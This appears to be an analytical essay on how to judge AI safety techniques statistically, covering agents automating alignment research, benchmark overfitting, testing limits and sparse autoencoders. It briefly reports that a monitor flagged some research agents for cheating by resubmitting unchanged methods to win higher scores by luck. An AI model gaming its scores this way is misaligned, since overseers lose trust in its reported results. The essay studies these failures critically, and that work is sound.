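Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave agents a broader task covering ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Every attempt had the same limit of about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

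The agents received scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure but never saw the test questions. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% on three benchmarks would score 43%, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2. If it made no progress on one benchmark, it would score zero, however well it did on the others.

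The number of attempts ranged from 44 for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), where the best method closed 96% of the gap, to 221 for sycophancy, where it closed 26%. On deception, the agents made 163 attempts in the main run and closed 82% of the gap, while Anthropic gives an average of 85% across several runs.

The best score so far can never fall, so its steady climb in plots of these searches doesn't show that the agents learned anything. On average, it reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Random attempts would produce much the same curve. If the average attempt closed none of the gap and the scores followed a bell curve, the expected best of 40 attempts would be 81% of the expected best of 160. The agents' later methods tended to score higher than their earlier ones, which is better evidence that they learned.

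Some attempts could raise a score only by luck. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Most of them resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about similar experiments at the organization Arcadia Impact, describes agents there doing the same.

### Searching on one benchmark

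Chen and colleagues also had agents search on a single benchmark. For prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark used for the search. It closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams of agents, each using a different benchmark. The teams scored 453 methods, and every team made progress on its own benchmark. On tests the teams had not used, models trained with the three winning methods were on average about as good as the untrained model. The agents had never seen a test question, so the benchmark's name and a stream of scores were enough to lead them to methods that worked only on that benchmark.

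In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They are mainly concerned about research tasks that are hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly to avoid this difficulty, but their single-benchmark searches show that a clear numerical score can also be misleading.

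### Did the agents find useful methods?

For each of the ten failures, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. For example, the agents searched for methods to reduce deception using parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and the researchers tested the resulting methods on DeceptionBench. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. If training made no difference, this would happen about once in 1,000 times.

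Some of these tests were more similar than others to what the agents had used during their search. For power seeking, the withheld test consisted of new games from a benchmark the agents had already used.

The researchers then took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one with the best withheld score. As they point out, this turned the withheld benchmark into a validation set, so they ran another test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked when used to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

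The improvements on tests that played no part in choosing the methods are strong evidence that the methods reduce the behaviours they target. The winner's curse may have inflated the scores from the search, but it can't explain these improvements.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Because the check used only 200 test prompts, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a later version of the paper, states that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

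A long search can also favour lucky methods, because among hundreds of attempts, some will pass such a check by chance. In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. To reject methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests, the researchers set a limit of 1.024 on a scale from 1 to 10. The winner's rating of 1.047 was slightly over the limit, and it passed only because its confidence interval just reached 1.024.

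### A trial on Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's safety training, closed 72%.

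In this trial, the Petri audit guided the search, so it was no longer an independent test. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on that audit, while the released model had no such advantage, so the real difference between them is probably somewhat larger than 7 points.

The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the comparison covers only the ten failures in the study, so it doesn't show that so few examples could replace the rest of the model's safety training.

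### Did the agents beat people?

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 proposals, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each proposal, but they never saw a score and couldn't revise their work. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the agents' figure is biased upward because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

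The most striking numbers exaggerate the difference. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with 20% for six human proposals, but the 85% is an average of winners and the 20% is an average of all six proposals. The best valid human proposal closed 51% of the gap, according to a chart by Chen and colleagues. (Another closed 68% but failed the check on general abilities.) In the main run, the agents' best result was 31 points above that of the best valid human proposal.

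The number of attempts could explain even that. The best of six draws from a bell curve is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the six proposals' mean of 20% and best of 51% suggest a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that mean and standard deviation, the best of 163 proposals would on average close about 85% of the gap, about what the agents achieved. Six proposals are far too few for a reliable estimate, and scores with many values near zero don't follow a bell curve. But the calculation shows that the agents could have won without better ideas than people.

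The timing supports the same conclusion. On deception, the agents needed 9.7 hours to overtake the best of six human proposals written without feedback. At the team's average pace, the agents would have made at least 30 attempts by then, with feedback after each one.

A fairer contest would let people see their scores and revise their methods, or allow the agents only one proposal each. But equal effort may not matter to someone who just needs a working method. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

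Chen and colleagues made one comparison with equal numbers of attempts. They started 30 searches from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so starting from one of these proposals gave no clear advantage. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had access to the same published research.

### Did the best technique win?

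On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same basic technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. That technique would have had about a 98% chance of producing the winner even if it were no better than the others, so its win is almost no evidence that it is the best.

The agents' preference for supervised fine-tuning is slightly better evidence, because on two other failures they switched to preference methods such as DPO when those scored higher. But they had read the same survey of earlier research and could see each other's results, so their choices were far from independent.

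A search can compare techniques if each one gets a search of its own. Chen and colleagues ran three more searches on sycophancy, each with a restriction on what the agents could use, and compared them with the original:

| What the agents could use | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
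| The same, plus learning from a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted technique | 26.4% |

Each search made at least 150 attempts. The search in the second row made the most and still scored lowest, so too few attempts can't explain the result. This is reasonable evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone works poorly on this problem. The difference between the last two rows is less certain, because the researchers ran each search only once. In a related experiment on the same model, differences of 6 to 9 points between search setups were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers also didn't test the restricted searches' winners on withheld data.

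Even within a single search, a higher rank did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the valid methods by their search scores and ran 100 Petri conversations with models from different parts of the ranking. Lower ratings are safer:

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
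| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The search scores separated poor methods from decent ones, but on deception the winner was no safer than a method from the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop tracking real safety beyond a certain point, that models this small may have little room left to improve, or that the gains may continue too slowly for this test to detect. Luck in the winner's search score could also contribute. Retraining the winner and several middle-ranked methods with new seeds and auditing them all would show whether rankings in the top half reflect real differences in safety.

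## Compare safety techniques with each other

Someone who picks the second-best coding model loses a little performance, but picking the wrong safety technique can do much more harm, because a team may wrongly believe a problem is solved and deploy the model. Safety is also harder to measure. Serious failures are rare, so a test of ordinary size may contain none, and an average can hide the worst cases.

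Suppose technique P fails 1% of the time on each of ten kinds of request, while technique Q fails 0.2% of the time on nine kinds and 5% on the tenth. Q has the lower average failure rate, 0.68%, but it fails five times as often as P on the tenth kind. A test of 200 requests spread evenly across the ten kinds includes only 20 of the tenth kind, and Q has a 36% chance of handling all 20 without a failure.

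### Twenty techniques, 200 tests each

Suppose a team compares twenty techniques that all fail 1% of the time, and tests each one 200 times. Each technique has a 0.99^200, or 13%, chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one of the twenty has a perfect record is therefore 1 − 0.866^20, or about 94%, even though all twenty are equally good.

A perfect record still leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 3. This gives the "rule of three":

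95% upper limit after no failures in *n* tests ≈ 3/*n*

For 200 tests, the limit is 1.5%. But the 95% applies only to a technique chosen before the test. If all twenty techniques failed slightly more than 1.5% of the time, the limit would be wrong for every one of them, yet over 60% of such contests would still produce a perfect record. Applying a Bonferroni correction for *m* techniques gives a safer limit:

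upper limit for a technique picked from *m* ≈ (3 + ln *m*)/*n*

With twenty techniques, the rule of three becomes a rule of six, and the limit rises to 3%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many tests are needed for a model with a given failure rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The last column extends this calculation to the chance that at least one of twenty techniques passes every test.

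| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 200 tests | Tests needed, one technique | Tests needed for each of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

As with training seeds, screening first takes fewer tests. The team could run 200 tests on every technique, then about 410 fresh tests on each of the two or three with perfect records, and judge those by the fresh tests alone. If three pass the screening, this takes about 5,200 tests, compared with 12,000 for testing all twenty thoroughly.

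The second stage matters even if one technique is much better. Suppose one of the twenty fails only 0.1% of the time. It will probably have a perfect record after 200 tests, but so will two or three of the others. If the team picks at random among the techniques with perfect records, it finds the better technique only 29% of the time.

These figures assume independent tests, but many safety tests consist of variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variations whose results have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction from Kaur reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones.

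Showing that one technique fails less often than another takes even more tests. Kaur calculates that each technique needs about 4,670 tests for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Testing effort is a second budget

Besides the number of tests they run, testers differ in skill, in how long they spend on each system, and in whether they adapt to what they find. A measured failure rate therefore depends on both the model and how it was tested.

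Suppose two techniques have the same hidden weakness, and each day of examination has a 10% chance of exposing it. The weakness is still hidden 59% of the time after five days, but only 4% of the time after 30. If one technique gets five days and the other 30, the first will usually look safer.

A technique looks better with more tuning and worse with more testing. If a team tunes its own technique longer than the baseline and tests it less closely, both choices favor its technique. Using the same fixed test for both techniques doesn't completely solve the problem, because the test's designers may have built it around known weaknesses of the older one.

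Studies may also count failures differently. A model that fails 1% of the time on a single attempt will fail at least once in ten independent attempts 9.6% of the time, so one study could report 1% and another 9.6% for the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing unlike quantities in this way or on poor measurements.

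A test procedure that produces many failures isn't necessarily informative. Kaur compares two imaginary procedures that both find a failure in 90% of unsafe models. The first also finds one in 10% of acceptable models, and the second in 85%. An acceptable model is therefore nine times as likely as an unsafe one to pass the first procedure, but only 1.5 times as likely to pass the second. To measure a figure like the 90%, testers need a model with a known fault, and they should report how often their procedure detects it.

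Testers also can't make up for a weak procedure by counting every step as a trial. If an expert makes 100 attempts and bases each one on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they aren't independent. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different tester or seed.

An unequal comparison of safety techniques is still useful if the more thoroughly examined technique wins, because that technique was at a disadvantage. The same is true of unequal tuning budgets when the method with less tuning wins.

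### Adversarial training and the missing baseline

Adversarial training was an early case in which a better baseline removed much of the apparent progress. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a classifier misclassify it. Adversarial training includes such altered images in the training data, and researchers measure the result by robust accuracy, the share of altered test images the model classifies correctly.

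By 2020, many papers had proposed improvements to the basic method. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long training reduced robust accuracy on the test images. Using the basic method and stopping training earlier matched the gains of almost all the recent algorithms.

Other ordinary settings mattered too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that papers used very inconsistent settings, and that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, enough to hide or imitate the benefit of a new technique. With a better common set of settings, some earlier defences reached new record scores.

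The right baseline can also change. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million generated images to the training data. The best model then came at the end of training, and stopping early made little difference. Without the added images, the best time to stop was before epoch 90 of 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A team that copied the old advice on when to stop could have weakened its baseline again.

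### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

A similar dispute concerns tools that work on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that expresses these numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned collection. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers could then read a feature to detect its concept, or strengthen or weaken the feature to steer the model. Both could help with safety, for example by detecting deception or suppressing dangerous behaviour.

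*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent, and the steering score combines them. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it.

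| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen using training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

"Difference in means" subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It uses labelled examples, which the ordinary SAE did not have. Using the same examples to choose an SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the original gap came from unequal information. Even then, the SAE detected concepts only about as well as counting words did, and the extra information did not improve steering.

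AxBench mostly covers ordinary topics, so it doesn't test safety directly. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the published feature labels are unreliable, and a poor label makes a good feature look useless.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that many features respond to a concept in the input without affecting the output. They kept only features that, when strengthened, made the related words more likely. These are the steering scores for the larger Gemma model:

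| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, best filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement over AxBench as nearly threefold, but their rerun raised the scores even before filtering, possibly because it used different instructions or because the judge's ratings varied. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the scores by 1.9 and 1.2. The comparison with LoRA and prompting is also uneven, because the filtered SAE scores leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the published LoRA and prompting scores cover all the concepts.

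The newest reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), is more favourable to SAEs. It relabelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. It then tried 20 steering strengths for each feature, using separate instructions to choose the strength and to score it. With labels from several forums, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though prompting remained better.

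They suggest that AxBench put SAEs at a disadvantage by using one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each method and concept. The improvement more likely came from the choice of features and labels. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that they were easier, and LoRA might have improved too if the researchers had rerun it. The experiment shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a team could expect to find a good one for a particular dangerous behaviour.

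For detection, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, giving each method ten hyperparameter settings. It tested whether adding SAEs to a toolbox of five ordinary methods improved results when validation data determined which method to use for each task. With plentiful, balanced data, the toolbox chose an SAE on 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs also failed to help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, SAEs did worse than logistic regression when the training data contained wrong labels and when the test data differed from the training data.

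In one follow-up, the results depended on how much of the text the baseline could use. SAEs beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the activations at the last token. They won on 19.6% when only the SAEs could use the whole text, and on 8.7% when the ordinary methods could use it too. The comparison that gave 19.6% was clearly unequal, although the drop to 8.7% involves only about half a dozen tasks out of at most 60.

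SAEs did better at finding labelling errors in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Logistic regression could also find them, but a single SAE feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and recommend SAEs mainly for exploring many questions with one reusable set of features. For a known target, they advise starting with a well-tuned classifier given the same labelled examples as the SAE. This advice seems right on the current evidence, since the favourable steering results depend heavily on which features the researchers kept.

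### Is the model safer, or just more capable?

Even with equal effort, a safety score may mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this by testing dozens of language models on both kinds of benchmark:

1. Standardize each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge.
2. Combine them into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models (the first principal component).
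3. Rank the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the ranks.

For chat models, the capability score had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks that people have used to measure alignment with human preferences. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two behaved almost like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with the capability score.

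*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a stronger model may also be more dangerous, because it can help with harmful tasks that a weaker one can't do. So a technique that damages a model can make it look safer. For example, AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect score, so comparisons need harmless tasks as well.

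Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The benchmark's correlation with ability, as measured by MMLU, also depended on the scoring method. It was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe cases, but only 0.16 for accuracy on safe cases alone.

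To adjust for capability, researchers can use a partial correlation, which estimates the relation between two scores among equally capable models:

partial correlation = (r_SO − r_SC × r_OC) / √( (1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_OC²) )

Here S is the safety score, O is some other outcome we care about, and C is capability. If S and O each have a correlation of 0.7 with C and 0.6 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for C is only 0.22, so most of their apparent agreement comes from capability.

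Wang and colleagues applied a rank-based version of this adjustment, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. After the adjustment, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of harmful compliance, which suggests that it measures more than ability. But the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and AgentHarm and the other compliance test measure much the same behaviour. The researchers detected no link between any of the three safety benchmarks they could check and success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but with about 20 models, they could easily have missed one.

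Small groups of models can also suggest relationships that don't exist. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognizing safe behaviour on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Researchers can avoid much of this by applying each technique to the same starting model and measuring safety and capability before and after. Suppose that among models without either technique, each extra point of capability is associated with an extra half point of safety. Technique G raises capability by 6 points and safety by 5, while technique H leaves capability unchanged and raises safety by 4. We would expect G's capability gain alone to raise safety by 3 points, so G improves safety by 2 points more than its capability gain predicts, compared with 4 for H.

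H therefore seems to improve safety more after adjusting for capability, but G produces the higher safety score. Someone choosing a model to deploy might reasonably prefer one trained with G, provided its extra capability doesn't create new dangers that the test leaves out. The adjustment is also accurate only if the assumed relation between capability and safety holds, and it might not hold for models trained with G.

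### Choose one, keep both or wait

There is enough evidence to prefer one technique if all of these conditions hold:

- It fails less often on fresh tests, and the difference remains significant after correcting for every technique still in the running.
- Both techniques had similar tuning and testing effort, or the winner had less tuning and more testing.
- The advantage remains at equal capability, and the model still does harmless tasks well.
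- No serious kind of failure becomes more common.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If a failure rate of 1% is unsafe, 0.5% is acceptable and the two rates are equally likely beforehand, the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure. If only one candidate in 20 is acceptable, the regulator needs about 1,500. A long search among mostly useless techniques, such as one run by AI agents, therefore requires more evidence about its winner.

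Keeping two techniques makes sense when the tests can't separate them, or when they fail in different cases and can work side by side. For example, a team could combine safety training with a separate monitor that checks the model's answers. The chance that both fail is:

both fail = failure rate of the first × share of those failures that the second misses

Multiplying a model's failure rate by a monitor's miss rate on other tests gives their combined failure rate only if the two fail independently. If both rates are 1%, the product is one failure in 10,000. But if the monitor misses 30% of the model's actual failures, harmful answers get through 0.3% of the time, or 30 in 10,000. The team should therefore test the monitor on cases where the model failed. It should also count false alarms, since two independent safeguards that each block 5% of harmless requests would together block almost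 10%. If both techniques change the model's weights, the combination needs its own tests, because one may undo the other.

The team should withhold judgement when a technique had no failures in a few hundred tests but the relevant failures may be much rarer than one in a few hundred, when one technique faced easier tests than another, or when nobody knows how many candidates the team tried. Meanwhile, the team can keep its existing safeguards, limit what the model may do and spend its next tests on the leading candidates.

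For the rarest failures, more testing of this kind may never be enough. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 tests without a failure can't double the odds in favour of safety if the failure rate in question is below about one in 70,000. Choosing between techniques for preventing such failures requires other evidence, such as an understanding of how each one works or a test that exposes the fault much more often than ordinary use would.
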